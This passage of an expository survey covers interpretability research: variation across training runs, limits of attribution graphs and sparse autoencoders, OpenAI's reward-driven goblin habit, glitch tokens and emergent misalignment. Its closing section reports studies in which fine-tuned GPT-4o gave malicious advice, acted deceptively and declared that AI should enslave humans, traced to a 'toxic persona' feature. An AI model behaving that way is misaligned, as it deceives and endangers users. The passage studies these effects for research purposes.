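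The route to a mechanism can also vary. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained 40 networks on modular addition with different seeds and tracked simple statistics of their weights. All reached a low error, but they took several routes, and some got there thousands of passes through the data sooner than others. Forty image classifiers all followed the same route. The researchers showed that this difference did not come from the tasks, because removing two standard stabilising components made the image classifiers sensitive to the seed, and stabilising the training of the arithmetic networks made them less sensitive.

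### Attention heads and features in different runs

Language models contain too many mechanisms to identify and compare by hand, so Bali and colleagues compared attention heads automatically. For each head in one run, they searched the same layer in each of the other runs for the head that distributed its attention most similarly over 100 prompts. The head's stability is the average of these similarities, and a value of 1 means that all the other runs contain a perfect match. They trained 50 copies of each of their smaller designs and five copies of each version of GPT-2 Small.

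In a network with eight layers, stability was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and the drop in stability was larger in deeper networks. Because the measure uses the best match among all the heads in a layer, it probably overstates how much the runs have in common. Within the later layers, less stable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions, although this correlation was small and noisy.

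Here too, variation depended on the training recipe. AdamW, a version of the training procedure that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made the heads of deeper networks much more stable with almost no change in the quality of predictions. Bali and colleagues also found more stability in the residual stream, the running total to which every head and perceptron adds its output. They measured similarity differently there, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

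A circuit found in one training run may not use the same attention heads in another. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how a Pythia model with 14 million weights distinguishes the meanings of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Two heads in the model's third layer attended to the adjective, and disabling them made the model worse at telling the meanings apart. To check whether these heads would recur, they repeated their analysis of how the heads develop on all the seeds of this model, and they report different patterns of specialisation across seeds.

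Some of these differences are only in labelling. If the second attention head in one run does what the fourth does in another, the mechanism is the same. Features can differ in labelling in a subtler way, because a network can store the same information along different directions of its activity, just as a rotated map still shows the same streets.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, claims that a rotation of the models' internal activity accounts for most of the difference between training runs. He trained a sparse autoencoder on one of nine Pythia models, each with 70 million weights, and applied it to the others. In most layers, it reconstructed their activity worse than a constant guess would. After he rotated each model's activity to fit that of the first, the same autoencoder recovered between 85 and 99 per cent of the variance.

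However, good reconstruction is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. In a much smaller network that McCann also studied, the autoencoder recovered 94 to 98 per cent of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activity. A rotation might therefore restore the reconstruction by matching the mean and covariance, even if the individual features differ. McCann's more direct test compared when each feature was active. The average correlation between runs rose from almost zero before the rotation to only 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The rotation clearly accounts for part of the difference between the Pythia models, but leaves much of it unexplained.

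The small networks also show that models can behave almost identically even when their corresponding parts play different roles. The networks checked sequences of brackets and gave almost identical answers. McCann aligned the networks as closely as he could, then measured how much removing each component harmed performance. The harm in one network predicted the harm in the others only moderately, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69.

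*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) separates what a model represents from where those representations are located and how they build up. It compares two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, on 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts. The concepts with many neurons of their own were largely the same in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.67. But those neurons were most distinctive around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. Unlike the other studies, this one compares models trained with different recipes, so it cannot show how much of the divergence would arise from the random seed alone.

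These results mean that a researcher who looks in a new training run for a circuit found in an earlier one may not find it, even though the new run has a compact mechanism for the same job. The failure shows only that this particular circuit is missing or is somewhere else in the model.

### How little a few runs can prove

Five copies of GPT-2 Small are enough to show that two runs can differ, but they say little about how often a rare behaviour occurs. If a behaviour has probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 0.05:

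p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, none showing the behaviour | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of this result if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 50 | 6% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 3% | less than 0.01% |

A behaviour that is absent from five out of five reruns could still appear in almost half of all runs. To bring that upper limit down to 1 per cent, a developer would need 299 runs without the behaviour. Likewise, a behaviour that appears in five out of five runs may appear in as few as 55 per cent of all runs.

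Intermediate results are no more precise. Two of the ten Pythia runs with 410 million weights failed, which is compatible with a true failure rate between about 3 and 56 per cent. Comparisons between recipes need even more runs. If a behaviour appears in three of ten runs with one recipe and six of ten with another, the recipes may well be equally likely to produce it. If they were, chance alone would create a gap at least that large in about 37 per cent of such comparisons.

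The run that prompted the investigation should not count towards the estimate. Suppose someone notices that a chatbot rhymes about drains, retrains it four times and never sees the habit again. Reporting one run in five would be biased, because the first run was certain to show the habit; nobody would have started counting otherwise. Only the four new runs are a fair sample, and they are compatible with any value of p up to 53 per cent, including values very close to zero.

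### Large models and other sources of contingency

Developers are least likely to train more than once the models that people most want to understand. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at models with 410 million weights because of the cost. They mention ten models with 7 billion weights that Madaan and colleagues trained from different seeds in 2024, but the saved copies are not public.

Small models may be a poor guide to large ones, and findings differ on whether larger models vary more or less between training runs. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models made more similar predictions, and Zhao and colleagues found that the larger Qwen model learned the answer format more reliably. But Bali and colleagues found less stable heads in deeper networks, the larger BERT varied more between runs than the smaller one, and the only two failures in *PolyPythias* occurred at the largest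 size. As models grow, their outputs on common text may become more predictable while their internal organisation becomes less so. It remains unclear how rare habits would change with size.

Changing the seed doesn't test everything that could have been different. The chatbot might rhyme about drains in all 20 runs because its training text includes a plumber's website written in verse. The habit would then be nearly necessary relative to the recipe. But if the developer had collected the text a week earlier, before the plumber put the site online, perhaps no run would have acquired the habit. In Ben-Menahem's terms, the outcome is insensitive to the starting weights but very sensitive to the data. Trying more seeds would not reveal this; the developer would have to remove the website and train again.

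Most experiments also change several random choices together. In *PolyPythias*, each seed fixed both the starting weights and the arrangement of the text, so a difference between two runs could come from either. Researchers can separate them by training a model with every combination of the two, which would take 25 runs for five sets of starting weights and five arrangements. If the behaviour appeared in every run with one set of weights and in no others, the starting weights would be the likely source.

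### Branching from a saved copy

Restarting from a saved copy of a model, as Lenski's group restarted from frozen bacteria, takes less compute than retraining from the beginning. If the copy was saved nine-tenths of the way through training, training 20 branches from it, each with the remaining data in a new order, takes about as much compute as two complete runs.

They could also branch from several points to find out when a behaviour became likely. For instance, the rhyming habit might appear in 3 of 20 branches from the beginning, 4 of 20 from a quarter of the way through and 19 of 20 from the halfway point. Something in the second quarter must then have made it much more likely, and the developer could search the data and weights from that period. The same method could help explain the two failed Pythia runs. If branches from shortly before the trouble began usually succeeded, the order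 of the later data would be part of the cause, but if they usually failed too, the weights would already have been in a bad state.

However, if the shared first half of training has already determined whether the chatbot will rhyme, 20 branches without the habit provide no more information about p than a single run, and the upper bound is 95 per cent instead of 14 per cent. A developer who can afford 20 branches would therefore learn more about p by taking five from each of four separate first halves than all 20 from one, although the extra first halves would cost more money.

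Some evidence suggests that training settles certain matters early. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Jonathan Frankle, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues split the training of image classifiers at different points and gave each branch its data in a different order. When the split came after an early period of training, the branches ended in the same basin of the error landscape. By contrast, McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT ended in different basins despite sharing all of their pretraining. Pretraining had taught them English but had not settled how they would judge whether one sentence implies another. Branches that split late can therefore differ greatly in what the final stage of training teaches, while revealing almost nothing about habits the model acquired before the split.

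## How much of a large language model current methods explain

Researchers measure how much of a model they can explain by replacing part of it with something easier to interpret and checking what is lost. The result depends on whether they count the model's internal activity, the influences on one output, or the prompts on which a person can understand the model's behaviour. Repeated training runs instead show how often a training recipe produces a behaviour.

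### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's version in *Circuit Tracing*. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates a model's multilayer perceptrons using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of the perceptrons in that layer and every later one.

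Transcoders imitate a model's perceptrons imperfectly. The largest transcoder for a small experimental model with 18 layers had 10 million features. When the researchers ran the model with this transcoder in place of its perceptrons, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so that easy tokens would not inflate the figure.

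To build a graph, researchers make the replacement model match the original exactly on a single prompt. They copy the original's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens each attention head reads, and add error terms equal to the difference between the perceptrons' real output and the transcoder's. Nobody can interpret the error terms, but their size shows how much of that output the features miss.

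With attention fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives 1.0 from features for Texas, 0.6 from features for capital cities, 0.3 directly from features for Dallas and 0.4 from error terms. Readable features then supply 83 per cent of the total of 2.3. Tracing these contributions back from the output gives a graph that can have millions of connections. The researchers then discard the least influential nodes, which typically removes nine-tenths of the graph's nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Tens of thousands of connections often remain, so they group similar features by hand.

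The last step is to test the graph on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct route from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

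Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is their own judgement and concerns a lightweight model from October 2024, so it may not hold for the much more capable models of 2026.

The other three-quarters of the prompts may still have compact explanations. A share this low could mean either that the method misses most explanations or that few exist, as the earlier calculation for a method that explains 26 per cent of behaviours shows. Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that a failure to find safety problems would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because they could easily have missed the problem.

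"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how a model writes rhyming poetry. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and suppressing them changed the ending, so the model had planned its rhyme. The paper reports finding planned words in about half of the poems examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the words the model planned.

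The method has a known gap in explaining attention. It copies the attention patterns, so a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. For many prompts, the graph therefore misses the most important step, even if the mechanism is simple.

### The dark matter of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity imperfectly. If x is the activity and x̂ is the reconstruction, the error is x − x̂, which researchers often call dark matter. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked how much of this error they could predict from x, using autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 9 billion weights.

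If a dictionary has no feature for cheese, the residual will contain the model's pattern for cheese whenever the text mentions it. A weighted sum of the numbers in x can often recover the strength of that pattern, so a linear formula should be able to predict the part of the residual that comes from missing features. Engels and colleagues fitted such a formula to 150,000 examples and tested it on 97,000 others. On average, it accounted for between 15 and 72 per cent of the residual's variance, depending on the autoencoder. Another linear formula, which predicted only the size of the residual, accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in size. Large autoencoders did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

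These results don't explain the predictable part. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026), Shi, Li and colleagues point out that the formula identifies predictable structure, not interpretable features. They also note that Engels and colleagues averaged their scores over the individual numbers in the residual. Some of these numbers vary much more than others, so the average is not necessarily the share of the whole residual that the formula predicts.

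In the middle layers, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the rest stayed roughly constant if the number of active features per token was fixed. Engels and colleagues suspect that this constant part contains few features that a larger dictionary would find. To check, they trained a new autoencoder on each part. As expected, the one trained on the predictable part did better, but only slightly. It left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the other, whose features were also slightly less interpretable.

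Restoring either part to the model improved its predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the part that resists explanation is not just noise.

They also fitted a curve to the share of variance that autoencoders with d features miss at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model:

share missed = 0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

This gives about 31 per cent for 16,384 features and 22 per cent for a million. If the curve held for dictionaries of any size, every dictionary would miss at least 18.6 per cent. But that limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested, and it applies only to autoencoders of this kind.

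### Why the published percentages do not compare

Adly Templeton and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that autoencoders Anthropic had trained on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in that layer's activity. Shi and colleagues present this figure alongside three others that researchers have also treated as measures of dark matter.

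| Source | Model | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | Variance in activity that the autoencoder reproduces | At least 65% |
| Engels and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Variance in activity that the autoencoder misses | 18.6% plus an amount that shrinks as the dictionary grows |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer experimental model | Influence from prompt to output that avoids error terms | 61% |
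| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts that gave the researchers satisfying insight | About 25% |

The 2024 figure in the table, 65 per cent, is a share of variance, and the 2025 figure, 25 per cent, is a share of prompts. There is no way to convert one into the other, so they are not evidence that researchers explained less of a model in 2025 than in 2024.

A component's share of the variance is a poor guide to how much it affects the output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers isolated a component that made up 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in a model's representation of a concept. Replacing it with another concept's component put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Replacing the rest of the representation instead did so in 5 per cent. An autoencoder could therefore reproduce over 90 per cent of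 the variance and still miss the part that most affects the answer.

The figure of 61 per cent depends on the length of the paths through the graph as well as the quality of the features. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with a set of separate transcoders for each layer, which had the same total number of features but scored only 37 per cent. The average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. If a fifth of the influence at every step came from error terms, a two-step path would avoid them 64 per cent of the time and a four-step path only 41 per cent. Much of the improvement could therefore come from shorter paths.

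### Small sets of components and fragile graphs

Some recent results seem to suggest that predictions depend on very little of a model. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, argues that researchers have counted far too many components because of how they treat influences that cancel out. Suppose some components add 8 to a token's score and others subtract 7, for a net of 1. The influence in both directions totals 15, so covering 90 per cent of it takes components worth 13.5, while covering 90 per cent of the net takes components worth only 0.9. Across Oskin's 18 models, the influence against the predicted token was typically about seven times the net. Measuring against the net reduced the count from thousands of components to dozens.

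He then tested even smaller sets. In a model with the same design as the smallest GPT-2, he switched off all but eight components at the position where the model makes its prediction, and the model still produced the same token. Eight randomly chosen components did not reproduce the token for any of 115 predictions. In twelve models from other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion weights, sets of 2 to 16 components were enough.

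These sets are small partly because Oskin switched off components at only one position, so the model could process the earlier tokens as usual. When he traced a prediction all the way back, it drew on 1 to 3 per cent of the model, which would be roughly 460 to 1,380 of the 46,080 components he counts in GPT-2. Identifying the components that matter also doesn't explain what they compute. Only a little over a quarter of what drives a typical unit in his main model falls into recognisable categories of tokens. The rest consists of the model's own concepts, which have no name in its vocabulary.

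Attribution graphs have a different weakness, which is that they assume the same features stay active after an intervention. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied autoencoders that score every feature, keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones and set the rest to zero. Suppose an autoencoder keeps two features, and the three highest scores are 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. An intervention that raises the third score to 3.2 brings that feature in at full strength and removes the one that scored 3.1. An attribution graph predicts neither jump.

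In five pairs of publicly available autoencoders for small Pythia models, switching off one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Li corrected the graph by selecting the features again after each predicted change. For one pair, this reduced the median error in predicting the next layer's features from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

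The corrected graph nevertheless did worse at predicting the model's output on a test of subject-verb agreement. Li found that the features entering and leaving the selection implied a larger change in activity than the model made. In a pair of autoencoders with no fixed number of active features, features switching on or off accounted for only about 5 per cent of the change. The fragility therefore comes largely from the selection rule, and a confusing graph does not show that the model's own computation is confusing.

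### A web agent that invents buttons

Current methods explain less of a model's behaviour on realistic tasks, where the input is long and changing. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* examines Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion weights, as it uses live websites. At each step the model received a list of possible actions, but 32.6 per cent of the 2,071 actions it chose were not on the list. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not among its options.

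A simple probe could predict these mistakes from the model's activity before the model wrote the first token of its answer. Given one mistaken and one valid action, the probe ranked the mistaken one as riskier about 80 per cent of the time. Steering the model along a direction found by probing corrected 85 per cent of the mistakes and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid actions. However, a small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect.

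The search for a circuit was less successful. The best intervention on particular attention heads and perceptrons corrected only 8.9 per cent of the mistakes. Experiments showed that the list of actions influenced the model's choice, but did not show which property of the list led to a mistake. The important part of the input also varied. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same value before, so it could recover the value from its history when the researchers corrupted the list. No interpretable feature from existing sparse autoencoders explained the mistakes.

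A circuit search usually assumes that the same few parts produce the behaviour in every example. These mistakes may have several compact explanations, each covering some of the cases, and a search for a single circuit would miss them all. They may also come from many small influences that can't be summarised briefly. The successful steering doesn't help decide between these possibilities, because steering can change the outcome without revealing how the model reached it.

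### Addition by many partial rules

Researchers have looked for a tidy algorithm behind language models' arithmetic, like the school method of adding the units, carrying if necessary and then adding the tens. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several models instead combine many partial rules. For instance, a neuron may respond when one of the numbers falls in a certain range and raise the scores of the answers that fit. No single rule gives the answer, but together such neurons accounted for most of the models' accuracy.

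Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, some features use the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate the sum. Others respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promote answers that end in 5. The model combines the estimate with the last digit to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the last digits, the answers spread over a range of about five, as expected if the model kept the estimate but lost the exact digit.

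This may be why Mueller and colleagues, in the benchmark described earlier, could not find where language models store the carry. A model that combines an estimate with a last digit does not need to carry. The failed search was good evidence against the schoolbook algorithm but not against every explanation.

How compact this explanation is depends on the level of detail. The idea of combining an estimate with a last digit can be stated in one sentence, but it does not predict every answer. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent in adding numbers below 100, which is fewer than the 10,000 possible sums but far more than the steps of the schoolbook method. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. They cite Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, who found evidence that language models use the clock algorithm, a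 method small networks use for modular addition. Many of the partial rules could be fragments of that simpler method, although some important features do not fit it.

### Transformers with sparse weights

Another approach is to train models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which almost all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. They looked for the circuits behind simple tasks, such as closing a string of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One circuit for this task detects the opening mark and whether it is single or double, then uses an attention head to copy that information to the end of the string.

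On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well. Circuit size therefore depends on more than the task, and some of the complexity in ordinary models comes from how training distributes a computation across their weights.

Finding a small circuit in a sparse model doesn't show that an ordinary model contains one, because the two may do the same task by different mechanisms, as the networks that learned modular addition did. Sparse models also need far more computation to train than ordinary ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had not found a way to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. They reported early attempts to connect sparse models to existing ordinary ones, which would be a more direct way to explain the models people use.

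### Undiscovered structure or irreducible detail

The residual may consist of structure that researchers have not found yet, or of detail that has no description much shorter than the computation itself. Some of it is certainly error that the autoencoder introduces, which is not evidence about the model. In Engels and colleagues' study, for example, the reconstructions were about 10 per cent smaller than the activity they were meant to match.

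The best evidence for undiscovered structure comes from cases where researchers know what a model represents. Shi and colleagues describe tests on transformers trained to predict moves in chess games. Simple probes, each trained to detect one property of the board, scored 0.98 out of 1, so the information was present in readable form. The best sparse autoencoder scored only 0.48 on the same measure.

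Autoencoders may also have difficulty with structures that span more than one dimension. Language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, for example, which takes two dimensions. A dictionary in which each feature is a single direction may need many features to approximate a structure that one sentence can describe. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has also suggested that most features may be so rare that current methods cannot detect them. If he is right, much of a model's structure could remain undetected even though each piece is simple.

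The first argument for irreducible detail is that part of the residual does not shrink as dictionaries grow. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI suggested that a model's activity might include an unstructured component similar to random noise. To test this, they trained autoencoders on pure noise. Doubling the dictionary size reduced the error by only about 3 per cent, compared with about 16 per cent for activity from GPT-2. Most of GPT-2's activity is therefore unlike noise, but a small noise-like component would produce the error floor that the fitted curves suggest.

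Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay on AI policy, makes a more general argument based on Stephen Wolfram's work. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its result with much less work than running it. He thinks machine learning succeeds partly because it can use such processes, which people would avoid if they had to understand every step. On this view, we could trace everything a network does and still have no general account of why it works.

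Lindsey and colleagues' conclusion that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully fits Wolfram's argument. But that argument shows at most that a network could contain irreducible processes, not that a particular behaviour depends on one. A process can also be irreducible in its details and still have simple regularities. Predicting the path of each molecule in a gas would take enormous computation, but a short law relates the gas's pressure to its temperature.

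The evidence for undiscovered structure is stronger, because the chess models provide confirmed examples of it and no one has found a comparable example of irreducible detail in the unexplained part of a language model. This difference arises partly because one successful probe can show that structure exists, while a failed search cannot rule out every possible description. The Alignment Research Center's conjecture that surprising structure always has a reason would not settle the question, because under the conjecture the reason could be as long as the network.

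### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to explain the rest. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete mechanistic understanding of a model, from pragmatic interpretability, which uses whatever knowledge of the internals helps with a particular safety problem. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious to pragmatic interpretability. They were disappointed with progress in reverse-engineering whole networks and decided to judge their methods by their performance on measurable safety-related tasks.

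Earlier that year, the team had reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after simple probes proved better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Other groups have had similar results. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison in which standard probes did better on average than probes that used autoencoder features in each of four difficult conditions, including scarce data and incorrect labels.

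Gao replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the field was still making progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, and cited the sparse transformers as an example. The two sides disagree more about which research will be useful soon enough than about what networks contain. The web agent illustrates both the pragmatic case and its risk. An engineer could use the steering method to prevent many mistakes without knowing what causes them, but if they don't understand why the fix works, they may not foresee that a new prompt format will break it.

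DeepMind's change of direction is weak evidence about whether compact explanations exist. We would expect slow progress if much of a network were irreducible, but also if existing methods often missed structure that is there. Autoencoders miss much of the chessboard, so the methods' low sensitivity is already a good explanation for some of the disappointing results.

### Whether rising coverage favours undiscovered structure

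Coverage has risen in several comparisons. Larger dictionaries leave smaller residuals, larger transcoders match the original model's next token more often, and the cross-layer design raised the share of influence that avoids error terms from 37 to 61 per cent. The remainder may also have compact explanations, but these gains do not establish this.

But coverage would also rise if the unexplained behaviour were irreducible. For the network that memorised half a million coin tosses, a table of 250,000 labels covers half of its behaviour. A longer table covers more, but it never becomes a compact description. Rising coverage is evidence of undiscovered structure only if the explanation grows more slowly than the coverage.

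Dictionaries are already very large. One in Li's study has 32,768 features for a layer whose activity consists of 512 numbers, so it needs about 34 million weights. Dictionaries for just two of the model's six layers have nearly as many weights as the whole model, which has 70 million. An explanation of one output can still be short because it uses only a few of these features, but a reader needs the dictionary to understand it.

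The cross-layer transcoder is better evidence, because it improved coverage without adding features. But each of its features has more outgoing weights, and part of the improvement probably came from shorter paths. A method can also score highly without finding the right features. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders trained on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. Two types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features.

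Coverage can rise because a model is worse. Oskin trained eight copies of his main model from different seeds, and three predicted text noticeably worse than the others. He scored each copy on how well a unit's weights identify the inputs that drive it. The five good copies scored between 33.6 and 38.4, and the three poor ones between 40.7 and 49.2. The poor copies had less variety in their internal activity, so there was less to explain.

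## Puzzling behaviours traced to their causes, and some still unexplained

A coverage figure is an average over many outputs, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular oddity has an explanation. Researchers have explained some oddities individually, and in several cases they traced the cause to the model's training history.

### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation, and the company began to investigate the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to count those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent after the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The model was using the creatures in metaphors. The increase did not seem alarming at first,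 but with GPT-5.4 both users and staff noticed an even bigger one.

A second analysis found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in one setting. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one called Nerdy had a standing instruction to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the other settings. If the model had picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

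The instruction explained some of the playfulness, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The company used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher.

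But goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations, where that reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the Nerdy instruction during training, and goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. With invented figures, mentions might have risen from 10 to 20 per thousand Nerdy answers and from 0.1 to 0.2 per thousand others. The habit could therefore spread while most goblin mentions still came from Nerdy answers.

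OpenAI thinks a feedback loop can strengthen such a habit. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples in later training, so rewarded answers that mention goblins teach the model to produce more of them. The company found many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's training data, and identified similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. By then GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

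This explanation traces the behaviour to the model's training history. OpenAI does not identify a feature or circuit that makes the model mention goblins, and it did not need to find one before acting. The evidence is strong but indirect, because the company does not report retraining the same model without the reward. Mentions fell when it retired the Nerdy setting, but that shows only that the setting had been eliciting them.

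The explanation also leaves open why the reward favoured goblins, when a reward for playful language might just as well have favoured pirates or puns. If another language model did the scoring, which is common, its preference for certain metaphors would come from its own training. Alternatively, the reward may have favoured any playful image, and the model may have happened to use goblins early and often. In that case the choice of creature was contingent, and the same training recipe with a new seed might have produced a model fond of pirates. Several models in a row had the habit, but this does not settle the question because they were not independent runs. The data for GPT-5.5 already contained the creatures.

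### Words that GPT-3 could not repeat

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that some versions of GPT-3 could not repeat certain strings of text, now called glitch tokens. When they asked one version to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Other strings led to evasive replies or insults.

Rumbelow and Watkins were studying embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent each token in its vocabulary. When they grouped tokens with similar embeddings, they noticed a cluster of strange tokens whose embeddings were close to the average for the whole vocabulary. They then gave these tokens to the model to see how it would respond.

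The cause seems to be a mismatch between the text used to build the model's vocabulary and the text used to train it. Developers build the vocabulary before training, from a sample of text, and give common strings a token of their own. SolidGoldMagikarp was the name of a Reddit user who posted in a forum where members count upwards together, one number per post. The name was apparently common in the vocabulary sample but almost absent from the training text. Training adjusts a token's embedding mainly when the token occurs, so the model never learned what to do with this one.

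This explanation combines history with mechanism. If it is right, other models should have glitch tokens wherever their vocabulary and training text do not match. Sander Land and Max Bartolo tested this systematically in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). They searched for tokens whose weights resembled those of tokens never used in training, then checked the candidates by asking each model to repeat them. They found glitch tokens in models from many developers.

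Nobody has shown why the answer was "distribute". If the token's embedding had hardly moved from its random starting values, a different seed would probably have led to a different wrong answer. In that case, almost any run of the same training recipe would have had trouble with the token, but the particular word was contingent.

### From insecure code to malicious advice

Emergent misalignment is a more serious puzzle about fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. Afterwards, on subjects unrelated to code, the model gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and declared that AI should enslave humans.

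According to Nature Asia's summary of the later journal version, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. In the *Nature* version, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) say their experiments clarify some of the mechanisms but leave many aspects unresolved.

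In a control experiment, the training examples gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson in computer security, and the broad misalignment did not appear. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause it. The misalignment seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever would write it for an unsuspecting user.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that bad advice has the same effect as bad code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly could rob a bank. Training on correct answers to the same questions did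 not make the model misaligned.

They then compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They measured how much each feature's activity had increased on 44 test questions and selected 1,000 candidates. They strengthened each candidate in the original model and kept the ten that were best at producing misaligned answers. Weakening these features in the fine-tuned models reduced the misalignment. The most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined.

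Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model by rewarding wrong answers, without showing it any examples of them. This too caused broad misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer. They suggest that the training may be using a representation the model already has. The model's written reasoning sometimes referred to taking on a "bad boy persona".

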